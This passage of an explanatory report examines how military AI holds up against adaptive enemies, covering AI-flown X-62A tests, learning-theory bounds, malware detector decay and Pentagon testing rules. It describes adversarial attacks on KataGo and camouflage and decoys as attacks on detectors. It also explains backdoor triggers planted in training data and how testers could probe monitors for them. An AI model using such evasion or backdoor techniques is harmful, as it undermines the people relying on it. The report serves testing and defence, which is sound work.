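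The programs have since flown real aircraft. In December 2022, several piloted the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 12 test flights against simulated opponents, according to CSIAC's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet*. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reported that in September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights with a crewed F-16 and came within 2,000 feet of it. These flights tested the programs with real air and engines, which a simulator only approximates.

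In an April 2026 test, the X-62A made 27 practice intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights, according to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) says the program used targeting data from an operational sensor that detects heat. This brought back some uncertainty and made the test much harder than one in a simulator that supplies exact targeting data. But to find out how the program copes with an enemy, the testers would have to let the T-38's pilot use flares, clouds and decoys, and try again after seeing what worked.

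DARPA's next programme, AIR, is about groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors for nearly everything they know about the enemy. Valpiani, an official quoted by DARPA, said many hard questions remain about how combat AI will perform in "the extreme fog and friction of modern warfare".

### Games with hidden pieces

In StarCraft, a computer game about building and commanding armies, players see only what is near their own units and buildings. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) lists StarCraft among the games in which self-play has surpassed human performance. The StarCraft program AlphaStar trained in a league, a population of programs that included some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Wang and colleagues suggested that leagues might produce more robust players than plain self-play, but would require more computing.

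In Go, a player can always choose one best move and show it openly, but in a game with hidden information, a player also has to be hard to predict. Suppose a drone crew can watch only one of two roads each night, and enemy convoys have taken the northern road on 70% of nights. On past data, always watching the north looks better, because it would have caught 70% of convoys, while choosing a road by coin toss would have caught 50%. But once the convoy commander notices that the crew always watches the north, he sends everything south and the crew catches nothing, whereas the coin toss still catches half.

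Exploitability measures this danger. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the amount each player could gain by switching to the best reply to the other's strategy, averaged over the players. If a caught convoy counts as 1 for the crew and −1 for the commander, the commander can gain 0.7 by always going south. The crew can gain nothing, because watching the north is already its best reply to the commander's habits. Exploitability is therefore 0.35. If both sides choose between north and south by tossing a coin, neither can gain by changing strategy, so exploitability is zero.

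Hidden information also makes it harder to look ahead, because the value of a position depends on what the opponent may be hiding. In the board game Stratego, players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that years of expensive industrial research had failed to produce a program that could match the best human players. The team built a Stratego program, Ataraxos, using new self-play and search methods designed for games with hidden information.

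Programs now beat strong humans at several games with hidden information. In fog-of-war chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to, a program called Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying skill (*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, 2025). In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program for a fast online strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

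These results are good evidence that fog alone doesn't stop a program from learning to play very well. They are weaker evidence of robustness, because KataGo had a superb record too. The two best Generals.io players won 26% and 36% of their games. They may have been lucky in the fog or found a tactic that worked. Researchers could check by seeing whether the players won more often as the matches went on, or by training an attacker against a frozen copy of the program, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

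### Fewer tries, looser rules

KataGo's attackers had advantages that an enemy in war would rarely have. They could run its network on any position, as often as they liked, and the program did not change in response. An army trying to fool a drone's detector may see only a few drones pass overhead, and often won't know what they detected. The other side may also retrain the detector in the meantime.

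However, an attacker can do much of the search on a substitute. The ring attack, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacking program had never played either one and can't beat a human amateur. Pelrine needed only game records. An army could practise on a captured drone, if it managed to get the software running, or on a commercial detector trained on similar pictures. The search may also become easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an opponent to find situations in which a program plays badly.

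In other respects, war is harder for the defender than Go is. KataGo's attackers could only place a stone or pass, while an enemy in war can bring a new weapon or jam a radio. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests a mild version of this by letting an adversary block some of a trained program's moves, mostly in simplified poker. Jamming a drone's radio link limits its pilot in much the same way. In a game with 50 possible states, carefully chosen blocks did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones, and in a version with 5,531 states they did 4.8 times as much. Further training didn't restore the programs' performance.

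KataGo's developer could also tell when his program had lost, because every game of Go ends with a score. NATO had no such score when it counted the Serbian tanks it had hit.

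## What learning theory and robust training can guarantee

KataGo lost to new attacks even after nine rounds of training against old ones. Testing can miss weaknesses, so a proof that covers untried attacks would be very valuable. Learning theory contains such proofs, but they all assume some limit on how the data can change or what the opponent can do. An enemy will look for ways to exceed that limit, and can sometimes do serious damage within it.

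### From old error to new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how badly a classifier trained in one setting can do in another. Leaving aside the errors that come from small samples, they proved that

error in new setting ≤ error in old setting + ½ × divergence + λ

The divergence measures how much the inputs have changed in ways that matter to this type of classifier. Two classifiers of this type may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and half the divergence is the largest difference between the two disagreement rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates across the two settings that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

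Suppose a tank detector is wrong on 5% of old pictures, the divergence is 0.6 and λ is 2%. Its error on new pictures is then at most 5 + 30 + 2, or 37%.

The proof compares the detector with the best joint classifier, which might be wrong on 1% of pictures in each setting. Wherever the two disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 6% of old pictures. In the new setting, that limit rises by half the divergence, to 36%. Where they agree, the detector is wrong only if the joint classifier is too, which adds at most 1%. The detector's error in the new setting is therefore at most 37%, and may be far lower.

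An army can estimate the divergence without labels by training a program to tell old pictures from new ones and measuring how well it does. But using a limited sample of pictures adds a fourth term to the bound. For a type of classifier with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 100, this term is about 22 percentage points at 95% confidence with a million pictures from each setting. With 10,000 pictures it is above 100%, which makes the bound useless. Modern image models are far more flexible than this, so the formula is better for understanding why a detector fails than for predicting how often it will.

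Decoys can raise λ. In the earlier example, an area held 100 vehicles and 1,000 other objects, and the enemy added 300 decoys. Suppose the decoys look exactly like vehicles and the detector made no errors before they were added. It now flags every decoy, so it misclassifies 21% of the 1,400 objects. The bound gives an upper limit of 36% on the error rate, of which 19.5 percentage points come from the change in inputs and 16.2 from λ.

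The joint classifier that achieves this λ never labels anything a vehicle, so its only errors are the 100 real vehicles, which make up 9.1% of the old objects and 7.1% of the new ones. A commander would have no use for it, but it has the lowest combined error because the error rate counts a missed vehicle the same as a false alarm. More training on the same kind of picture can't lower λ, because the pictures don't show the difference between a vehicle and a decoy.

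λ can be large even if the pictures haven't changed at all, as with the white pickup that began to carry a mortar team. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that a divergence of zero may therefore not be enough. Some training methods try to reduce the divergence by adjusting a network until its internal descriptions of old and new pictures look alike. This can backfire. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), earlier researchers found that one such method left a much higher λ than an ordinary pre-trained network. It may have removed details that help to tell the classes apart along with the differences between the settings.

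A cleverer algorithm would not remove these limits. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a method with no labelled examples from the new setting cannot guarantee success if the inputs differ too much between the two settings, or if no single classifier does well in both. This holds even if the correct label for every picture stays the same. One popular method gives more weight to old pictures that resemble the new ones. They constructed pairs of problems that look identical to the learner, where this reweighting greatly helps in one problem and does great harm in the other.

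Labelled examples from the new setting help. Ben-David and colleagues showed that if training gives equal weight to errors in the two settings, the weighted error differs from the true error in the new setting by at most half of (½ × divergence + λ). In the tank example, that is 16 percentage points instead of 32. But a small labelled sample adds random error, and the enemy may have changed his vehicles again by the time the labels arrive, which would mean a new divergence and a new λ.

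### Protection within a chosen distance

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation prepares for a whole range of possible data instead. The designer chooses a radius r, and the algorithm looks for the decision x that minimises

the highest average loss under any distribution within distance r of the training data

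A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the least average amount by which you would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the data are engine temperatures and the radius r is 5 degrees. The guarantee then covers an enemy who cools all his tanks by 5 degrees, half of them by 10 or a quarter of them by 20. It therefore holds even if he concentrates this total cooling on the tanks he most wants to save. If he cools every tank by 10 degrees, the distance is greater than r and the guarantee no longer applies.

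Even inside the radius, the guarantee may be a poor one. If the lowest worst-case error the algorithm can find is 30%, the army knows only that the error won't exceed 30%. (In practice it also has to allow for the limited size of its training sample.)

With one more assumption, it is possible to say something about shifts beyond the radius. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, assume that moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L. If the new data lie at distance D from the old, the part of their bound that depends on the radius is

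L × (D − r, or zero if r is larger than D) + penalty(r)

The penalty is the largest increase in loss that a shift within the radius could cause for the decision that was best for the old data. A larger radius reduces the first term and raises the second.

The team gives an example in which this protection achieves nothing. The loss is |1 − xz|, where the designer chooses x between 0 and 1, and z was always 1 in the training data. Ordinary training chooses x = 1, which gives zero loss on those data. If z then moves to 1.8, the loss is 0.8. Robust optimisation with a radius of 0.5 also chooses x = 1, so it has the same loss. With a radius of 1 or more it chooses x = 0, a decision that ignores the data, so the loss is 1 whatever happens to z. The example is deliberately simple, and in other problems the robust decision does better than the ordinary one.

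Li and colleagues compare this with robust satisficing, which accepts a somewhat higher loss on the old data so that the loss grows more slowly as the data change. In the same example, accepting a loss of 0.2 on the old data leads to x = 0.8. If z moves up to 1.8, the loss is 0.44 instead of 0.8, but if z moves down to 0.2, it is 0.84 instead of 0.8. They find that robust optimisation has the better bound when designers know the size of a shift but not its direction, and that satisficing can have the better bound when designers know the direction but badly underestimate the size. An enemy who learns which direction the designers expect has a reason to shift the data in another.

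Some recent results show how much stricter a plan must be to withstand a given shift. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) considers interventions that should stay within a budget, where ε is the acceptable chance of overspending. It measures a shift by the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Guarding against every shift up to r then means meeting a stricter limit of ε − r on the original data. Similarly, suppose an army accepts a 10% chance of running out of interceptor missiles. To guard against a shift of 4 percentage points, its plan must have at most a 6% chance of running out on past data. No plan is good enough to guard against a shift of more than 10 points, because the limit would be below zero.

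Protecting against small shifts can sacrifice little performance. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) shows that, for a standard method of designing automatic controllers, the performance lost grows at most with the square of the radius. Halving the radius therefore cuts the upper bound on that loss to a quarter. But the smaller radius doesn't help if the enemy can easily move beyond it.

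Adversarial training applies the same idea to each picture separately. For every training picture x with label y, an algorithm searches for the small alteration δ that most increases the loss, and the model trains on the altered picture. The aim is to minimise the average, over all training pictures, of

the highest loss(x + δ, y) for any δ no larger than ε

Researchers often set ε, the most each pixel may change, to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A white stripe on a dark green truck might change a pixel from 60 to 230. That is 170 steps, more than 20 times the limit, so a model that resisted every permitted change could still miss a striped truck. Raising ε to 170 would let the algorithm that alters the training images erase the truck, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

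There is also no guarantee inside the limit without a separate proof, because the search may miss the worst alteration. Certification methods can supply such proofs, mostly for small alterations. Training on pictures with painted stripes is more realistic, but designers have to guess which patterns the enemy will use.

### When the enemy responds to the model

An enemy changes his data for a reason and at some cost. Strategic classification, a branch of learning theory, takes both into account. An opponent whose features are x sees or guesses how the classifier works, and switches to the features x′ that maximise

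gain from being classified as x′ − cost of changing from x to x′

Suppose a detector flags any vehicle with a heat score of 50 or more, and covers lower a tank's score by one point for every $100. If a crew will spend up to $2,000 to escape detection, any tank that scores below 70 without covers can escape. The designer can lower the threshold to 30 to catch every tank that started at 50 or more, but the detector will also flag ordinary trucks that score between 30 and 50. If the price of covers then falls to $50 a point, tanks that started below 70 can escape again. The designer needs to know what escaping is worth to the enemy and what it costs him, and neither is easy to find out in a war.

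Performative prediction covers the more general case in which using a model changes the data it is later trained on. If D(θ) is the data that results from using model θ, retraining stops changing the model once θ is the best model for D(θ).

For example, suppose an army predicts the percentage of convoys that will take the northern road, sends the same percentage of its drones there, and then uses the percentage that actually went north as its next prediction. If the army predicts θ percent, the enemy sends 80 − 0.5θ percent of his convoys north. Starting from 70%, the predictions go to 45%, 57.5% and 51%, and settle near 53%. If the enemy reacts more strongly, sending 120 − 1.2θ percent north, the predictions go from 70% to 36%, 77%, 28% and 87%, and eventually alternate between 0 and 100%.

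The general theorems similarly show that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. But convergence may be of little use. The predictions are correct once they settle near 53%, but a convoy still has only about a 50% chance of meeting a drone on its road.

A minimax strategy doesn't depend on predicting the enemy's response. The army lists everything the enemy might do and chooses the strategy with the best worst result. Here are some invented hit rates for two types of drone:

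| | Enemy paints his trucks | Enemy covers the engines |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with an ordinary camera | 30% | 70% |
| Drone with a heat camera | 80% | 20% |

An army that always sends the same type can be sure of hitting no more than 30% of trucks. If it chooses at random, sending ordinary cameras on 60% of flights and heat cameras on 40%, it hits 50% whichever column the enemy chooses. This works only if the enemy can't tell beforehand which type is coming.

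The original calculation was correct, but it left out the enemy's option of painting his trucks and covering their engines. If he does both, ordinary cameras hit 30% and heat cameras 20%, so the 60–40 mixture hits 26%. The army can then guarantee at most 30%, by sending only ordinary cameras.

Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, tried a more elaborate version of this in a small simulation. A planner assigned 20 military assets to five bases in the Indo-Pacific, and an opponent who could see the assignments shifted his attention to where it did the most damage. The planner then moved the assets, and the cycle repeated until the plan stopped changing or ten rounds had passed.

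When the planner's initial picture of the threat was deceptive, this raised a combined score for readiness, coverage and cost by up to 158% compared with a planner who ignored the opponent's response. It brought no clear benefit with two other initial pictures, and with a fourth the process didn't always converge. The opponent could only change the weights of threat scenarios already on the planner's list, so these results are not evidence of protection against unlisted attacks.

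### Learning while the target moves

A model that keeps learning can do without a complete list of the enemy's options, but it needs time to learn each change. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) works out how much a learner loses while it adapts. The learner makes T successive decisions and gets noisy feedback after each one, while the losses from the possible decisions change. V is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any decision's loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of somebody who knew the best decision at every step.

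For a broad class of problems, in which the costs are convex (shaped like a bowl, with no false low points) and the feedback gives a noisy estimate of the slope, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order

V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Dividing by T gives an average regret per decision of order (V/T)^(1/3). If the costs never change, the average is of order 1/√T, which shrinks faster. The table sets the unknown constant in the formula to 1.

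| Decisions (T) | Total change (V) | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

If the total change stays at 1, making a thousand times as many decisions reduces the average regret by 90%. If the total change grows in proportion to the number of decisions, the extra experience brings no improvement, and Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee that the average regret will shrink towards zero. An enemy who repaints his trucks at regular intervals, as in the retraining example for Ukraine, can keep the total change growing in this way.

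This is a worst case, and some enemies will do less well. For example, an army that only switches between two paint patterns also makes V grow with T, but a model that retains both patterns will soon handle either. The analysis also covers an opponent who watches every decision before choosing his next change, as long as his changes total no more than V.

The method that achieves this rate is simple. The learner starts again after every Δ decisions, largely forgetting the older data. Long batches give it more time to learn, but their data become more outdated. If the learner's regret against the best fixed decision in a batch is √Δ, the total regret is at most

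(T/Δ) × √Δ + 2 × Δ × V

For 32,000 decisions and a total change V of 1, the best batch length is 400 decisions, and the total regret is 1,600 + 800, or 2,400. If V is 8, the best length is 100 and the total regret is 4,800. Eight times as much change doubles the regret and means restarting four times as often. An army has to estimate V in advance to choose the batch length. An enemy can change very little for months, so that the army settles on long batches, and then make many changes during an offensive.

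Feedback in war is often poorer than this, because an army that searches one road may not learn what it would have found on another. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) studies a learner that sees only the result of the option it chose. It proves a lower limit on regret of the same order, multiplied by d^(2/3), where d is the number of features that describe each option. With eight times as many features, the limit is four times as high. In the proof, the opponent divides the time into equal blocks and uses his knowledge of the learner's method to pick a new problem for each block.

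Low regret doesn't necessarily mean good performance, because regret is measured against the best decision available at the time. If decoys are so good that no detector can be right in more than 20% of its alarms, a learner with zero regret will still be wrong in at least 80% of its own.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An army that can't prepare for every change might still detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether an algorithm can learn to detect such inputs from familiar examples alone. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that no algorithm can do so in every case and gives conditions under which one can.

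The main obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar pictures can look alike. Suppose 20% of each kind fall in a group where nobody can tell them apart. A detector that accepts the whole group misses 20% of the unfamiliar pictures, and one that rejects the whole group loses 20% of the familiar ones. However the detector treats the group, its two error rates add up to at least 20%. The better choice depends on how common unfamiliar pictures will be and what they will look like, and the training data contain no information about either. If the enemy makes decoys that are indistinguishable from real vehicles, the error rates add up to 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

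Detection may be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for classifiers of limited flexibility, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to classifiers of any kind. A finite set of familiar examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar data, so the examples alone can't determine which boundary is right.

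Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection is possible if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The algorithm can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. But nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough unless there is also a limit on how widely the familiar inputs spread.

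Suppose real tanks give heat readings between 40 and 60, the training examples are 42, 50 and 58, and τ is 5. The algorithm accepts readings from 37 to 63, so it rejects an unheated canvas decoy at 20. If the enemy warms the decoy to 57, the algorithm accepts it. The algorithm still works as designed, but it relied on a gap between the readings of tanks and decoys, which the enemy has removed.

This makes detection more promising against new paint than against good decoys. A truck with white stripes may look very different from anything in the training data, so a detector could flag it for a person to check. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do reasonably well on standard tests because the test data have convenient properties, such as a clear gap between the two groups. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should not expect one detection method to work everywhere.

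### Large pre-trained models

A large model trained on very varied data could do better for two reasons. More of the enemy's changes may resemble something it has already seen, and a single model may be able to do well in more settings, which would lower λ. Recent results for robots show that losses can still be large.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 programs that control a simulated robot arm, most built on large models that combine vision, language and action. The robot follows instructions such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The researchers made 22 kinds of change before a task began, including moving objects and altering the camera, and 20 kinds during it. Changes made beforehand cut the programs' average success rate by 25 to 42 percentage points, and changes during the task cut it by 17 to 33. The table shows how five of the programs performed under the changes made beforehand,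 which the researchers grouped into six categories.

| Program | Usual success | Average after changes | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| X-VLA | 95.0% | 61.2% | 42.1% |

Robustness has improved somewhat. OpenVLA, one of the older programs, kept about half of its usual success rate, while MolmoAct2 kept nearly three quarters. But these figures are averages that give every change a fixed weight, and an enemy would concentrate on whichever change did the most harm. One change to the way the robot carried out its actions reduced 15 of the 17 programs to 5% or less. X-VLA came only fifth on the average, but it would be a much better choice than MolmoAct2 against an opponent who could cause that change.

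Training for robustness didn't help much. The two programs designed for it lost 33 and 35 points under changes made beforehand, about as much as the others. A version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on data from an earlier robustness test averaged 59.2%, while a similar version without it averaged 59.3%. Training on one set of changes therefore seems not to have helped, on average, with another.

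Some of the failures suggest that the programs relied on patterns learned in training. When the researchers removed the object the robot was supposed to pick up, it still made the grasping movement. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless text, it moved in nearly the same way. They rightly add that these results don't prove the programs had memorised the tasks.

The test has no matching group of small models trained from scratch, so it can't show how much pre-training helped. Its tabletop results may not carry over to a battlefield, though performance was also uneven on the remote-sensing benchmarks mentioned earlier. In other research, on programs that learn by trial and error, none of the studies Wibowo and colleagues selected had tested a change in how the program observes its surroundings, which jamming a sensor or covering a camera would cause.

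An enemy could search for the most damaging change, as KataGo's attackers did, whereas nobody did so in the robot test. If an army built its weapons on a pre-trained model that anyone can download, a weakness the enemy found in his own copy might work against all of those weapons. The army could retrain its version to make such an attack harder, but it would have to check that the retraining had removed the weakness.

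## Testing a military model and stating how robust it is

Proofs cover only limited kinds of change, so armies have to rely mostly on tests. In their RAND study of network defence, Steier and colleagues propose a way to measure how quickly a detector goes out of date. They looked at two tasks, spotting network intruders and recognising malware (software written to do harm). In both, attackers keep changing their methods and many of the examples carry dates, so testers can measure the decline in a detector's performance without waiting for a war.

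### Decay rates and shelf life

In a dataset segmentation test, testers divide dated examples into periods, train a detector on an early period and measure its accuracy on later ones. Suppose a malware detector trained on files from 2022 correctly classifies 96% of other files from that year, 93% of files from 2023 and 90% of files from 2024. Its decay rate is three percentage points a year. If its owner needs at least 84% accuracy, its shelf life at that rate is four years, after which it needs complete retraining. Steier and colleagues recommend such tests for every AI-based security system.

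They also recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples of a measurement are likely to come from the same distribution. To apply it to file sizes, a tester compares the share of old files below each size with the share of new files below it, and takes the largest gap. If 60% of old files but 45% of new ones are under 500 kilobytes, and no other size gives a bigger gap, the result is 0.15. With 1,000 files in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.06 one time in 20, so the files have almost certainly changed. With 50 files in each sample, that limit rises to about 0.27, so a gap of 0.15 could easily be due to chance.

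This test needs no labels, so a unit can run it as soon as new data arrive. But it doesn't measure how much a shift harms the detector. With a million files in each sample, even a gap of 0.002 is statistically significant, though the detector may work as well as ever. The test also misses concept shift, because the inputs look the same as before. Steier and colleagues found that how easy shift is to detect depends on the dataset, so there is good reason to use both tests. An enemy may also attack shift detection itself, and *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies such attacks.

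Fast decay also limits how good a detector can become, because old examples become less useful. An army that labels 1,000 pictures a month and can use only those from the last six months never has more than 6,000 to train on, fewer than a single Maven algorithm might need.

### Newer evidence from malware

Measurements of malware detectors published since RAND's January 2024 study vary widely. *TESSERACT* (2024) used 259,230 Android apps from a five-year span, a tenth of them malware. It found that the performance of well-known detectors could be up to 50% lower in practice than biased testing had indicated.

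One of the biases comes from ignoring dates. If testers split the apps at random, the detector trains on some apps that are newer than those in the test, so it learns about tricks that would have been new to it in real use. Another bias comes from testing with too much malware. Suppose a detector flags 95% of malware and 2% of harmless apps. If half the test apps are malware, 98% of its alarms are correct. That share falls to 84% if a tenth of the apps are malware, and to 32% if one in 100 is.

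To compare detectors over time, *TESSERACT* introduced a measure called AUT, for area under time. For scores f₁ to f_N in N successive periods, it averages each neighbouring pair and then averages the results:

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive quarters has an AUT of 0.67, and so does one that scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6. The two are about equally good for a company that faces malware all year, but an army whose enemy can wait until the fourth quarter should prefer the second.

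Regular retuning significantly improved performance in *TESSERACT*, but it may not be enough. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) found that Android malware detectors became both less accurate and less resistant to deliberate attack as the gap between training and test dates grew. Retraining reduced this decline but did not eliminate it. An army that tests a model against deception when it is new, and later checks only its accuracy, could therefore miss the period when the model is easiest to fool.

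Some detectors hold up much better. In August 2026, *MalBERT-Temporal* reported an F1 score of 97.84% for a Windows malware detector trained only on samples from before 2020 and tested on samples from throughout 2020. The detector's builders set its threshold to allow false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files. This limit is strict, but a network that scans a million harmless files a day would still get about 1,000 false alarms.

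The people who wrote that malware in 2020 were trying to get past the security software of their own time, since the detector being tested did not exist yet. Tests on old files are therefore good for measuring how a detector handles change in general, but they provide little evidence of how well it works once somebody has studied it.

### A change timed for an offensive

A model's shelf life is a forecast that change will continue at about its past pace. This is often reasonable for camera wear, new car models or the output of thousands of unconnected criminals, but an army can save up its changes for when they matter most. If new disguises appeared at random about once a year, the chance of one appearing in any given fortnight would be about 4%. If an enemy develops a disguise in secret and first uses it on the opening day of an offensive, the chance for that fortnight can be nearly 100%,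 and earlier pictures will contain no sign of the disguise.

In January 2023, before the Excalibur shell's hit rate collapsed, an estimate of how long the shell would stay effective would have been based on how much the Russians had jammed so far, even though the important question was how much more they could jam.

Updating a model on a regular schedule can help the enemy. If an army updates its detector every 90 days and the enemy learns the dates, he can change his vehicles the day after an update and face an outdated detector for 89 days. If he changed them at a random time, he would have 45 days on average. The army can shorten either period with an emergency update, but only once it has noticed the change.

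Shelf life is still useful as the maximum time a unit should use a model before replacing it, even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. To learn how badly the model could perform before then, testers need people who try to make it fail.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and updated it in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A held-out test set can't meet that standard, because its pictures don't change in response to the model.

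The 2023 text replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023) calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test can ensure success against an enemy who hasn't acted yet. But the policy sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient", so two testers could draw opposite conclusions from the same results and both comply with it.

Software such as Maven is hard to classify as a weapon system because it proposes targets but leaves people to choose the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system would require a new definition.

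The rule is also under revision. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three Pentagon memoranda from January 2026 that set a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI. On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego said one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how he would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing.

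Gallego's concern is reasonable, but if an enemy changes his methods every two weeks, the results of a three-month test will be out of date by the time it ends. Short tests that a unit repeats after every update would suit such a war better than one long test before fielding. However, officials who want speed may shorten the long test and never fund the repeats.

### The National Academies' review of the Air Force

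Much of the Pentagon's testing experience comes from aircraft and missiles. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the Air Force's testing methods in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The introduction reports that the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except perhaps in secret programmes. Of the 80 AI projects it had funded by April 2021, 74 drew on research and development money.

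*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter by a National Academies committee, treats camouflage as an attack on a model because it lets an enemy corrupt the data without breaking into a computer. The committee wanted more research with red teams, groups who play the enemy. It proposed one scenario in which the enemy can use only camouflage, concealment and denial, and another in which he also tries to break into the computers.

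The committee found that research on attacks mostly assumed unrestricted access to the model, and thought such attacks were unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems. That is a fair judgment of attacks that calculate exactly which pixels to change. But the committee also accepted that an attack developed on one model may work on another. And a soldier can hang a camouflage net without any access to the model. The committee also found that defences built against known attacks don't work against new ones. A year later, Tseng and colleagues reported much the same about defences for the Go program KataGo.

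Some attacks are almost impossible to find by testing. In a backdoor attack, the enemy plants examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern on a vehicle's roof. Even if the trigger were only a block of nine black or white pixels, a tester would have to try 512 patterns in each possible position, which comes to more than five million cases if there are 10,000 positions. The committee proposed testing the monitor, a separate program that checks for bad results. Testers plant their own backdoor, trigger it and check whether the monitor detects it.

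The committee's definition of robustness is less satisfactory. A component is robust if it can meet mission requirements when the environment varies, and testers check this by introducing variations such as weather, noise or new objects. A detector that passes in rain and fog could therefore count as robust even if it was never tested on a repainted truck. The committee also says these tests can give operators a specific list of the conditions in which the system works, which is a better use of them.

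It also suggested considering "battle reserve" models, which an army would presumably keep back until a war. This would deny data to the enemy, who can't tune his decoys to a model he has never faced. The benefit depends on how much the reserve model differs from the ordinary one. If both were trained on the same pictures, the same decoys may well work against both. The army would also have to keep retraining the reserve model while it was not in use.

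A later chapter, the National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), said that tests in controlled surroundings give over-optimistic results, while tests in the open can endanger bystanders. It called for models that report their own uncertainty, and saw great promise in conformal inference. To use this method, testers might take 99 labelled pictures that the model did not train on and score how badly the correct label fits each one. They take the 90th score, counting from the best fit, as a limit. For a new picture, the model then lists every label that fits at least that well, for example "tank or tractor". The list includes the correct label at least 90% of the time.

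The method works with any model and any data distribution, and a long list of labels usefully warns an operator that the model is unsure. But the 90% guarantee holds only if the new picture comes from the same distribution as the 99 earlier ones. An enemy who makes his tanks look like tractors can cause the method to return a short list with the wrong label on it, which an operator would read as confident.

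### Testing the people as well

The committee found that nobody understood well how attacks on AI affect the people who work with it. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College, goes further and argues that militaries focus too much on the model's reliability. When software proposes a plan or predicts what the enemy intends, there may be no right answer to score it against, and a plan that failed may still have been the best available. Pfaff would ask whether the people and the software together notice changes, explain them sensibly and revise their view faster than the enemy does.

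Pfaff accepts that reliability is a fine standard for a program that identifies vehicles, because operators can in principle check an identification and retrain the model if it was wrong. In war this check often fails. NATO took three months to publish a lower count of the tanks it had hit in Kosovo, and nobody saw where many Excalibur shells landed. The ability to notice and correct errors therefore matters for vehicle detectors too, perhaps more than he allows.

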